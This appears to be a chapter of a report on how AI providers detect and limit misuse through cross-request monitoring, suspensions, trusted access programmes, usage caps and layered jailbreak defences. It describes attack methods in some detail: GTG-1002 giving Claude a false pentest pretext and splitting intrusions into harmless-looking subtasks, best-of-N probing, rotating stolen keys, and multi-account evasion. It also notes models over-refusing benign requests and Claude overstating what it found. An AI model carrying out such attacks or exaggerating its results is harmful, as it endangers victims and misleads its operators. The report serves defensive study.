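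A request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to fix the code or someone who wants to attack it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses this example to explain why intent is hard to judge from one request. Later requests may make the intent clear, for instance if the user then asks how to run an exploit against someone else's server, but a careful attacker will spread those requests over separate conversations.

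Another pattern is repeated probing, as in best-of-N jailbreaking, where an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites this as one reason to store requests for a while and analyse them together. A single failed attempt could come from an honest user who worded a question badly, but hundreds of near-identical attempts are hard to explain that way.

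Some patterns show up only across several accounts. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes the company's ban of a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, and generated short comments and political cartoons criticising US technology policy and tariffs. Anyone may ask for a political cartoon, but these accounts looked suspicious because their users did the same things in the same way and also asked ChatGPT to edit work reports.

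Several flags on one account are much stronger evidence than a single flag. Suppose a service has a million harmless accounts, each sends 100 requests a month, and its classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of requests at random. The chance that an account collects at least k false flags is

1 − Σ C(n, i) fⁱ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0 to k − 1.

Here n is the number of requests, f is the false-positive rate, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i requests out of n. About 48,800 of the accounts would get at least one false flag in a month, but only about 20 would get three or more.

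False alarms fall more heavily on users whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Google's preferred probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, and a penetration tester may send such prompts all day. At that rate, someone who sends 100 of them has about a 97% chance of getting at least three flags. A host that bans accounts by counting flags would therefore ban most of the security professionals who use it, so it needs a person to check what the account is doing.

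### From a flag to a suspension

The host first has to link requests to a user. In its own chat application, it can use the login. For API traffic, OpenAI can use the safety identifiers that developers attach to requests. OpenAI suggests making each one by hashing the user's email address or internal ID, which turns it into a code that does not reveal the original. It recommends identifiers but does not require them. They also don't carry over between APIs, so a developer who sends them with text requests has to send them separately with image requests.

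Automated systems score the traffic because there is too much for people to read. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days. Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days and says its staff can't read stored conversations by default. If a system flags something, a small set of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. A model can also summarize weeks of requests for the reviewer.

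What happens next depends partly on the developer's setup. The table shows OpenAI's rules for API traffic that repeatedly looks like hacking.

| Customer's arrangement | What OpenAI may do |
|---|---|
| No safety identifiers | Suspend the whole organisation's access to the model |
| A safety identifier for each user | Suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings |
| Zero data retention (ZDR) | Block individual requests, and also suspend the user or organisation if the activity continues |

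Suppose a company runs a coding assistant with 5,000 users, and one of them starts using it to break into other people's systems. User identifiers let OpenAI suspend that one person, whereas without them all 5,000 could lose the assistant. OpenAI has no stored prompts from customers with zero data retention (ZDR), so individual blocks make up for the missing history.

Customers who think OpenAI suspended them by mistake can ask support to restore access before "the 7-day period" ends, which implies that a suspension for suspected hacking normally lasts a week. But in OpenAI's general procedure for GPT-5, the seven days come between the warning and the cut-off.

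If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it can block that user's identifier from its models, and it says it currently has no way to unblock one. The developer could give a wrongly blocked user a new identifier, but a user who did break the rules could also get one by opening a new account. OpenAI therefore asks developers to stop blocked users from re-registering, and warns that a developer's whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

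A host can respond to suspected abuse without banning the account. It can hold back an answer while it runs more checks, lower the account's usage cap or, if it has trained the model for this, have the model refuse more of that account's requests.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers who were using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

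The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping to test defences. They also built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The software kept track of the whole attack, so no agent needed to be shown all of it. Anthropic had trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour, but that training did little to prevent misuse when the agents were given a plausible story and only part of the plan.

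Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, and writing and testing an exploit. A human operator then took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the break-in. In another, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, extracted password hashes, created a hidden account for later use, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

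Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than any person could type. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, using Claude to help analyse the data. It banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

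The bans stopped the group from using Claude through those accounts, but they couldn't recover the stolen data or remove the hidden accounts in the victims' systems. Anthropic found evidence that the group had already handed its access to those systems to other teams for longer-term spying. Only the victims could lock those teams out, so the notification probably mattered more to them than the bans.

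Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign started, so readers can't calculate how long detection took. Detection came too late for the organisations the group had already entered, though it may have protected some of the others. Anthropic has since improved its classifiers for hacking and begun prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### What newer threat reports add

GTG-1002's methods have spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes spies, criminals and lone activists using similar methods. The table gives the scale of five hacking operations.

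| Who was behind it | Reported scale |
|---|---|
| GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted; over 300,000 national identity records taken from one government agency |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted; more than a dozen possible unknown software flaws found in a single month |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment | Data taken from about 200 customers of one software company, in one of several break-ins |
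| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in roughly four days |
| GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist | About 140,000 records taken from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions |

These figures measure what the attackers did before Anthropic stopped them. They can't show what share of abuse the company catches, because nobody knows how many operations it missed. Anthropic also says it chose the most notable cases, so they aren't typical of misuse.

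A host may have only hours to stop an attack. One of the ShinyHunters break-ins went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another, the attackers started with a token stolen from one developer and had full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A review that takes several days is too slow to stop attacks like these, though it can stop the next one. The cartoon campaign in the OpenAI case was different because political influence builds slowly, so a ban in the second week still prevents most of the posts.

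Anthropic found none of this hacking on its Fable or Mythos models and credits their safeguards. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 was available for less than three months of the period. The only misuse Anthropic reports on these models was one case of distillation. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) says that in the report Anthropic accuses two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. Distillation is another pattern that a host may detect only across many requests, since each one can look ordinary.

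A provider also has records only of its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models for different parts of an operation, as one Chinese influence operator did. Each company may then see only part of the pattern unless the companies share what they find.

### Stolen keys, resellers and new accounts

An API key is a secret code that identifies a customer to the host. Anyone who steals one can send requests that appear to come from that customer. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers took an AI key from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

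The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. According to Anthropic, he built a tool that searched publicly available software packages for exposed keys, tested them and switched between the ones that worked. His requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners. Because he switched between keys, no single account held the whole pattern of his activity.

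A host can look for signs that an account's key has been stolen, such as a sudden change in behaviour when an accounting firm's account starts scanning foreign networks at night. It should then cancel the stolen key and tell the owner, because banning the account would punish the victim. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Large companies with zero data retention (ZDR) therefore give up a safeguard that protects them as well as others.

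Fraudulent resellers also use stolen keys to sell cheap access, replacing each key when its allowance runs out. The host then receives requests from many strangers under one customer's name. One group, GTG-50021, advertised discounted access to Claude but sent its buyers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the buyers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

Someone whose account is banned can open another. Identity checks make this harder, but criminals have ways around them. GTG-50020 used bots to open accounts on trading and marketplace sites, paid services to solve CAPTCHAs, and automated steps to pass identity verification. It also lured people to fake verification pages that passed their details on to the real service, then took over their sessions once they had passed the check. Those sites weren't AI services, but an AI provider that relies on identity checks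 could face the same tricks.

Many companies reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which further complicates detection. Anthropic partly addresses this by applying its retention rule on every platform that offers the models it covers, but on Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform the stored data stays with the cloud partner. An attacker who splits the work between platforms may therefore be harder to trace than one who uses a single account.

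### Trusted access

The same information about an account can justify weaker safeguards. In a trusted access programme, a provider checks who a user is and what work they do, then lets them make requests that it would block from others. This helps penetration testers who keep setting off false alarms.

OpenAI began its cybersecurity programme, now called Daybreak, in February 2026. It has two levels above ordinary access, and the table shows what each allowed in November 2026, according to OpenAI.

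| Access | Who can get it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Nothing |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with stronger checks | Fewer refusals on general models, including Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |

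The programme also shows that removing the safeguards around a model can have little effect if the model itself still refuses requests. In August, OpenAI said that Daybreak Blue removed the system-level safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. It then tested several models on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the safeguards on and 2.0% with Blue access; the model itself refused nearly all the rest.

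OpenAI got past this by training another model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, from GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model completed 95.0% of the same requests, compared with 57.3% for the previous cyber model. The test covered only advanced work that Blue was never meant to unlock, so it is weak evidence of how much Blue helps with everyday defence. But it does show a drawback of training refusals into a model that everyone uses. A provider can loosen a classifier for a professional by changing a setting, but may need a second model to get around a trained refusal.

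Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program. It offered a single level of access until Anthropic introduced three tiers with Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they have the required security controls. Anthropic says independent researchers can apply only for the Defense Access tier. OpenAI similarly doesn't accept individual applications for Red.

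An approved account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so OpenAI requires individuals with Blue access to sign in with a physical security key. This makes it much harder to take over an account with a stolen password. GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from internet addresses that the customer has registered, so a stolen API key isn't enough to use it. Customers may not resell Daybreak access or use it in products for their own clients. Attackers do seek access to restricted models. GTG-50020, for example, tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

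Providers can also let defenders benefit from a model without giving them direct access. In OpenAI's partner programme, an approved security company uses the model on a client's behalf, and OpenAI says the client doesn't get access to it. Anthropic has added Mythos 5 to its Claude Security product, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

None of these checks can show what someone will do after approval. An employee of a real security company may still attack a system without permission, so trusted users need monitoring too. An earlier version of Anthropic's programme required data retention for these users, and Anthropic told customers with zero data retention (ZDR) to set up a separate workspace for the programme.

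### The privacy objection

Monitoring across requests requires storing them, which some customers can't easily accept. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that this rule overrode zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because of privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A law firm's prompts, for example, may contain privileged material that Anthropic's reviewers aren't allowed to read.

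Anthropic first responded by restricting who could open the stored data. It then designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) with more than 100 customers. Under EFS, the records can stay in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any flags to the customer. The customer's staff review the flags, so Anthropic employees don't have to read anything. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to find people to deal with the alerts.

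OpenAI announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. It also keeps the records with the customer, or stores them on OpenAI's servers under keys that only the customer holds. The main difference is that the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets a very short summary of the type of activity and its severity (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI can use this summary to decide whether to restrict the account.

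Sending alerts to the customer works well if the culprit is a thief with a stolen key or a dishonest employee, because the customer has good reason to stop them. But if the customer is the attacker, they learn from the alert that they have been detected. OpenAI's summary handles this case better because the company can act without the customer's cooperation. However, two facts about an alert are not enough to tell a real attack from a false alarm, and a customer who appeals may have to show OpenAI the conversations that the system was meant to keep private.

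Neither system removes all privacy concerns. Software still has to process the customer's text, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that OpenAI had not published the technical details when it announced its system. OpenAI's system doesn't cover ordinary ChatGPT plans, which never had ZDR. OpenAI also keeps images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material for manual review, even for ZDR customers, because the law requires it to report such material.

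By November, OpenAI required ZDR customers to set up Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic has been more flexible. Its *Covered Models* keeps 30-day retention as the default for every Fable and Mythos model up to version 5.2, but lets eligible companies use the Fable models with ZDR for internal work until EFS is ready. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check these companies' requests, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse. Until EFS is ready, however, it has no stored prompts from these companies to search for attacks carried out slowly or split into parts.

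## Limiting how much and how often a user can ask

To enforce a usage limit, the host only has to count what an account sends, so it can apply the limit even to customers whose conversations it never stores.

Providers set request limits, which cap how many times an account can call the model per minute or per day. Token limits cap how much text the model reads and writes, since a request with a whole code repository attached costs far more to serve than a short question. Spending limits cap the bill, and limits on parallel sessions cap how many conversations or agents an account can run at once.

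Most usage limits exist because computing capacity is scarce and expensive. When Anthropic raised Claude's limits in 2026, it also announced a deal with SpaceX for more capacity. Safety is a secondary purpose, and limits set to manage capacity are often too loose for it. An account that can send 60 requests a minute can send 86,400 a day, which is plenty for testing jailbreaks. Spending limits protect more directly because they cap how much a thief can use a stolen API key before the owner notices.

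Limits can also interfere with other safeguards. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that if a classifier blocks a request and the fallback model's rate limit is used up, the API returns a refusal. The refusal is safe, but users of a busy application may be left without answers.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt to get past a safeguard succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

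1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the Gray Swan test of hidden instructions, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was an estimated 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of success per attempt would be 1 − (1 − 0.085)^(1/15), or about 0.6%, for Astra and about 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is only a rough reading, because Gray Swan averaged its results over different scenarios. If attacks on Astra always worked in 8.5% of the scenarios and never worked in the others, the average success rate would be 8.5% for both a single attempt and 15 attempts. The average chance that a single attempt on Astra succeeds could therefore be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%.

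Using the test to predict the results of more attempts increases the uncertainty. If every scenario were equally hard, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 45% of the time against Astra and 88% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If all the successes came from a few scenarios in which attacks always succeed, the figures would stay at 8.5% and 27.0%. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than either estimate. A provider choosing a cap should therefore measure success at several numbers of attempts, as OpenAI does when it plots Gray Swan's estimates for one, 10 and 15 attempts.

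A cap lowers the number of attempts, n, while training and classifiers lower the chance that each attempt succeeds, p. The chance of at least one success is close to n × p when it is small, so halving either number roughly halves it. On the simple reading of the Gray Swan results, this chance would be about 8% for either four attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol or 15 on Astra.

That cap would be hard to enforce against hidden instructions, however. The person who plants them isn't the customer whose requests are counted, and can send the same email to thousands of people. Account limits are better suited to jailbreaks, where attackers have to send the requests themselves.

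### When accounts are cheap

An attacker with several accounts can use the full cap on each one. Suppose a jailbreak attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working and each account gets ten attempts a day. An attacker with one account has about a 0.1% chance of success per day, while an attacker with 20,000 accounts can make 200,000 attempts a day and should expect about 20 successes.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When the company banned one account, another took its place. A cap works against such a network only if the host can link the accounts and count their usage together, or make new accounts hard to open.

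Few ordinary customers would accept a limit of ten requests a day, but a host could count only the requests that a classifier flags and slow the account down after the tenth. This would still inconvenience security professionals, who get more false flags than other users, but less than a ban would.

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes an AI developer that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for making Claude reveal its internal reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the developer used the techniques that worked in a larger attack. Under a limit of ten requests a day per account, the test would have taken more than three years with one account, but only about a day with 1,200 accounts.

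The case also shows that the formula stops applying once an attacker finds a technique that works, because later attempts are no longer independent and may succeed nearly every time. A cap can delay the discovery, but the host still has to notice the technique and block it.

### Charging for blocked requests

A provider can also make attempts expensive. But in June 2026, according to Bricken and colleagues, Anthropic did not bill for input tokens on any of its production models when a classifier blocked a request before any output.

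Anthropic has since made exceptions for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, customers now pay for requests that the classifier for biology, distillation or frontier model development blocks before any output. The company says it charges for these requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It chose the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Cybersecurity requests blocked before any output are still free, so professionals whose work most resembles an attack don't pay for them.

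If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. If each attempt costs c, the average cost of a success is c/p. At one cent per attempt, a safeguard that fails 1% of the time costs about $1 to beat, and one that fails once in 100,000 attempts costs about $1,000. Charging per attempt therefore adds little protection to a weak safeguard. It also does little to deter someone using a stolen key or credit card, since the victim gets the bill.

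If the classifier wrongly flags an honest customer's biology question to Opus 5.5, the customer pays for the blocked request and then for the fallback model's answer, although Anthropic gives a credit for part of the cost of switching. Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks the charge for blocked requests has deterred, so it is hard to judge whether the deterrence justifies charging honest customers.

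### Distillation on a large scale

Companies often distil their own models by training smaller, cheaper versions on the larger model's answers. Anthropic objects when competitors secretly do this with Claude, which it doesn't offer commercially in China.

When someone distills a model by training another on its answers, the harm comes from the volume of requests. One of Anthropic's example prompts asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which is an ordinary request. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A single jailbreak may be all an attacker needs, but a single answer about data analysis is almost useless for training a model, so a limit that halves the number of answers takes away about half of what the distiller wanted.

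In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Google cited a smaller attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini.

The number of exchanges then grew. Anthropic counted over 151 million by Alibaba from May to July, which it calls the largest distillation attack it has measured. It attributes over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

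The traffic behind these totals was spread thinly across many accounts and days, so a limit is a less obvious remedy than the totals suggest. The table divides Anthropic's counts by the number of accounts and days. The figures for April to June come from a letter to two US senators, described in Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
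|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in a day | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), ten days in June | About 771,000 | 273 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | More than 28.8 million | About 25,000 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Under 6 |

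Even at Alibaba's peak, the average account sent one request every 100 seconds, a rate that a developer using a coding agent can easily exceed. Moonshot's accounts averaged fewer than six requests a day, so any cap low enough to stop them would also have blocked ordinary use of Claude. Activity varied between accounts, because Anthropic banned some during the campaigns and others may have been idle on many days. But the averages are low enough to show that a cap on each account would not have stopped most of this traffic.

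Anthropic made these counts and attributions itself, and the companies it accuses are competitors. The NSA, CISA and FBI reached similar conclusions in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, but give the total only as billions of tokens over millions of requests. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes how the distillers spread requests over pools of premium accounts to avoid usage limits. Central systems send each request to whichever service is available and has quota left.

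A limit can still help expose a distiller. The agencies advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company. Help Net Security also lists accounts that run around the clock. A distiller who avoids these signs has to leave part of each subscription unused, so they need more accounts to collect the same number of answers.

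Similarly, when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Slowing a distiller down may also not be enough, because Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

Providers therefore also try to make each answer less useful for training. Claude now gives users a summary of its internal reasoning, and a model trained on summaries learns less. The agencies also recommend subtly altering answers sent to suspected distillers, which has the same drawback for honest customers as Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

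Some frauds also depend on volume. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps, whose users thought they were talking to real people. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each conversation resembled ordinary role play, and nothing in Claude's instructions indicated how the apps made money from it. A limit would have reduced the number of victims, but this studio also used resellers to switch between accounts.

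### Harm that fits within the limit

Usage limits can't prevent harm that takes only one answer. If a model will explain a crucial step in making a nerve agent, a user needs only one request, and any workable cap allows at least one.

A larger task can also fit within an ordinary usage limit. Anthropic describes someone who used Opus 5 to write a whole grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus, covering the central hypothesis, experimental design, dosing and statistics. The research could help weaken such viruses or make them more dangerous. The user reached Claude through a reseller whose customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with it in a few days, but the application took only about an hour. A strict limit might have interrupted the reseller's business without stopping the application.

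Long agent tasks are hard to limit because an agent may make thousands of requests in a day whether it is repairing software or breaking into a network. A host that stops every agent after a fixed number of steps would interrupt both kinds of work. It might also act too late, because an agent can delete a database with one command near the start of its task.

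## Jailbreaks and the refusals a hosted model still needs

A usage limit won't prevent serious harm from a single answer, so either a classifier has to block the exchange or the model has to refuse. A provider that already runs good classifiers may reasonably ask why it should also train the model to refuse and to resist jailbreaks.

### The case for relying on classifiers

Users can't switch off a hosted model's classifiers, and the provider can retrain a classifier within weeks if someone gets past it. Trained refusals take longer to fix, and some evidence suggests that they add little. When Sharma and colleagues replayed prompts from their bug bounty, refusal training hardly reduced successful attacks, whereas adding two classifiers stopped nearly all of them.

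Providers have also released models whose refusals were easy to defeat. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol against biology jailbreaks without its classifiers, and the model refused only about a tenth of them at best. OpenAI still released the model to the public, protected by classifiers, account monitoring and bans. When the US government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic said government bodies, outside organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, and nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

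Refusals also cause problems for the provider. OpenAI had to train a separate model to get past them for approved security professionals, and they can interfere with its own safety tests. One of these tests covers the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat. Astra answered 63.3% of the questions correctly, but it refused so many that its score would be 90.0% if OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. OpenAI therefore couldn't tell whether Astra was above the 80% warning threshold, and assumed that it was.

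Anthropic and OpenAI both still train the model itself to refuse some requests, despite the arguments for making it as helpful as possible and leaving every decision about misuse to layers the provider can change. Anthropic doesn't expect any one safeguard to stop every jailbreak, so it combines several, a strategy called defence in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, uses the same term and lists model alignment alongside blocking safeguards, monitoring and sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment). After strengthening the classifiers for GPT-5.6, OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals for Astra.

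### How often the model refuses without help

To measure those refusals, OpenAI switches off its production safeguards and sends the model a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. It calls this a static test because the prompts don't change in response to the model's answers. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

| Subject of the jailbreak | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
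|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

The differences between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra are far too large to be due to chance. In cybersecurity, the 95% confidence interval is 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra.

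But the comparison is unfair to the older model, because OpenAI's automated attackers wrote the prompts specifically to jailbreak earlier GPT models, which were bound to score badly. On a broader mix of biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.3% for safety in the most severe category, and Astra scored 99.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore tended to refuse dangerous biology requests, but the tendency wasn't deep, because it gave way when the prompt was designed to defeat it.

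OpenAI also had to check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise the attacks in its training, so it took half of the prompts in each category from an attacker it had kept out of the training data. The card gives only the combined score for the two halves. Astra failed on 8.5% of the cybersecurity prompts overall, so it could have failed on up to 17% of those from the unfamiliar attacker, if all of the failures were in that half.

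In a second test, an automated attacker adapts its prompts over several turns based on the model's answers. OpenAI gives the attacker n attempts and counts the defence as successful only if the model avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. This is a sensible way to score a jailbreak defence, since an attacker needs only one attempt to succeed.

Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. The attackers were quite different from the ones OpenAI had used in training, so the improvement is better evidence of a deep disposition than the static scores are.

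A provider can't count on getting this improvement just by making its next model more capable. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on universal jailbreaks, Davies reported only a weak correlation between models' capability benchmark scores and their resistance to jailbreaks, with capability explaining about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the gains in safety to engineering effort.

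Stronger refusals can also make a model less useful. Astra refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests in OpenAI's tests, twice GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.1%. OpenAI warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse, even when requests are legitimate. A jailbreak score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### When the classifier and the model both fail

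An attack on a service with both layers succeeds only if the classifier misses it and the model complies. If C is the event that the classifier misses an attack and M is the event that the model fails to refuse it, then

P(C and M) = P(C) × P(M | C).

P(M | C) is the model's failure rate on the attacks that the classifier misses. It can be very different from the model's failure rate on all attacks, which is what the static test measures.

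GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 41% of OpenAI's cybersecurity prompts, and Astra failed on 8.5%. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of attacks, a figure invented for illustration. If the classifier and the model fail independently, about 2.1% of attacks get past both with GPT-5.6 Sol (0.05 × 0.41) and about 0.4% with Astra (0.05 × 0.085). Better refusals would then cut successful attacks almost fivefold with the same classifier.

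At the other extreme, every attack that beats the classifier also beats the model. In that case 5% of attacks succeed with either model, and the better refusals make no difference. The layers could also miss entirely different attacks, so that no attack gets past both.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, because some attackers are more skilled than others. Suppose 10% of attacks are skilled and 90% are ordinary. The classifier misses 41% of the skilled attacks but only 1% of the ordinary ones, which still averages 5%. Astra fails on 49% of the skilled attacks and 4% of the ordinary ones, which averages 8.5%. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, the share of all attacks that get past both is

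0.9 × 0.01 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.49 ≈ 2.0%.

This is almost five times the 0.4% estimated from the averages alone. The table also includes the same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming it fails on 95% of skilled attacks and 35% of ordinary ones.

| How the failures overlap | Attacks that succeed with GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks that succeed with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Skilled and ordinary attackers | 4.2% | 2.0% |
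| As much as possible | 5.0% | 5.0% |

In the mixed case, better refusals cut successful attacks by about half. A skilled attacker still succeeds about 20% of the time against Astra and the classifier together, down from 39% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The average is much lower, at 2.0%, because most attackers in the example aren't skilled.

Even a modest improvement can help the other layers. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with several steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one safeguard. If each attempt succeeds independently at the rate calculated above, an attacker who needs ten answers would have to make about 490 attempts on average with GPT-5.6 Sol and about 2,350 with Astra. Each failed attempt gives the account monitors another chance to detect the attacker. This advantage disappears if the attacker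 finds a universal jailbreak, because later attempts will then mostly succeed.

### Why failures overlap, and how to measure it

The classifier and the model may lack the same facts. If an attacker falsely claims to have permission to test a client's network, neither can check the claim from the conversation. The GTG-1002 hackers used this kind of story and also split the work so that each task looked harmless.

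The layers can also share failures because of how the provider builds them. If it trains both on one policy, neither will be trained to catch a harmful activity that the policy omits. If it strengthens both against the same automated attacker, both may be weak against methods that attacker never tries. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and account-level measures so that their failures are less correlated. That should help with gaps in the training, but it can't supply facts missing from the conversation.

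Activation classifiers may be more likely than separate models to be fooled by the same disguises as the main model, because they use numbers the main model computes, called activations. If a disguise leads the main model to process a dangerous request as an innocent one, the activations may contain little sign of danger. Testing is needed to find out how often this happens.

Attackers also create overlap by searching for prompts on which both layers fail, however rare those are in a random sample. When they attack the complete service, they discard every prompt that either layer stops and keep working on the ones that get further.

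To measure the overlap, a provider can run the same attacks through each layer separately and then through both together. It tests the model with the classifiers off, and the classifiers in a mode that records verdicts without blocking. Testing output classifiers also requires harmful answers from a model without refusal training, because a model that refuses produces nothing harmful for them to classify.

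Suppose the provider does this with 1,000 attacks. The classifier misses 50 and the model fails on 85. If the failures were independent, about four attacks would beat both. If the provider finds 20 instead, the model is failing on 40% of the attacks that the classifier misses, so the model is a much weaker second layer than its overall failure rate of 8.5% suggests. The provider should then read those 20 attacks to see what they have in common.

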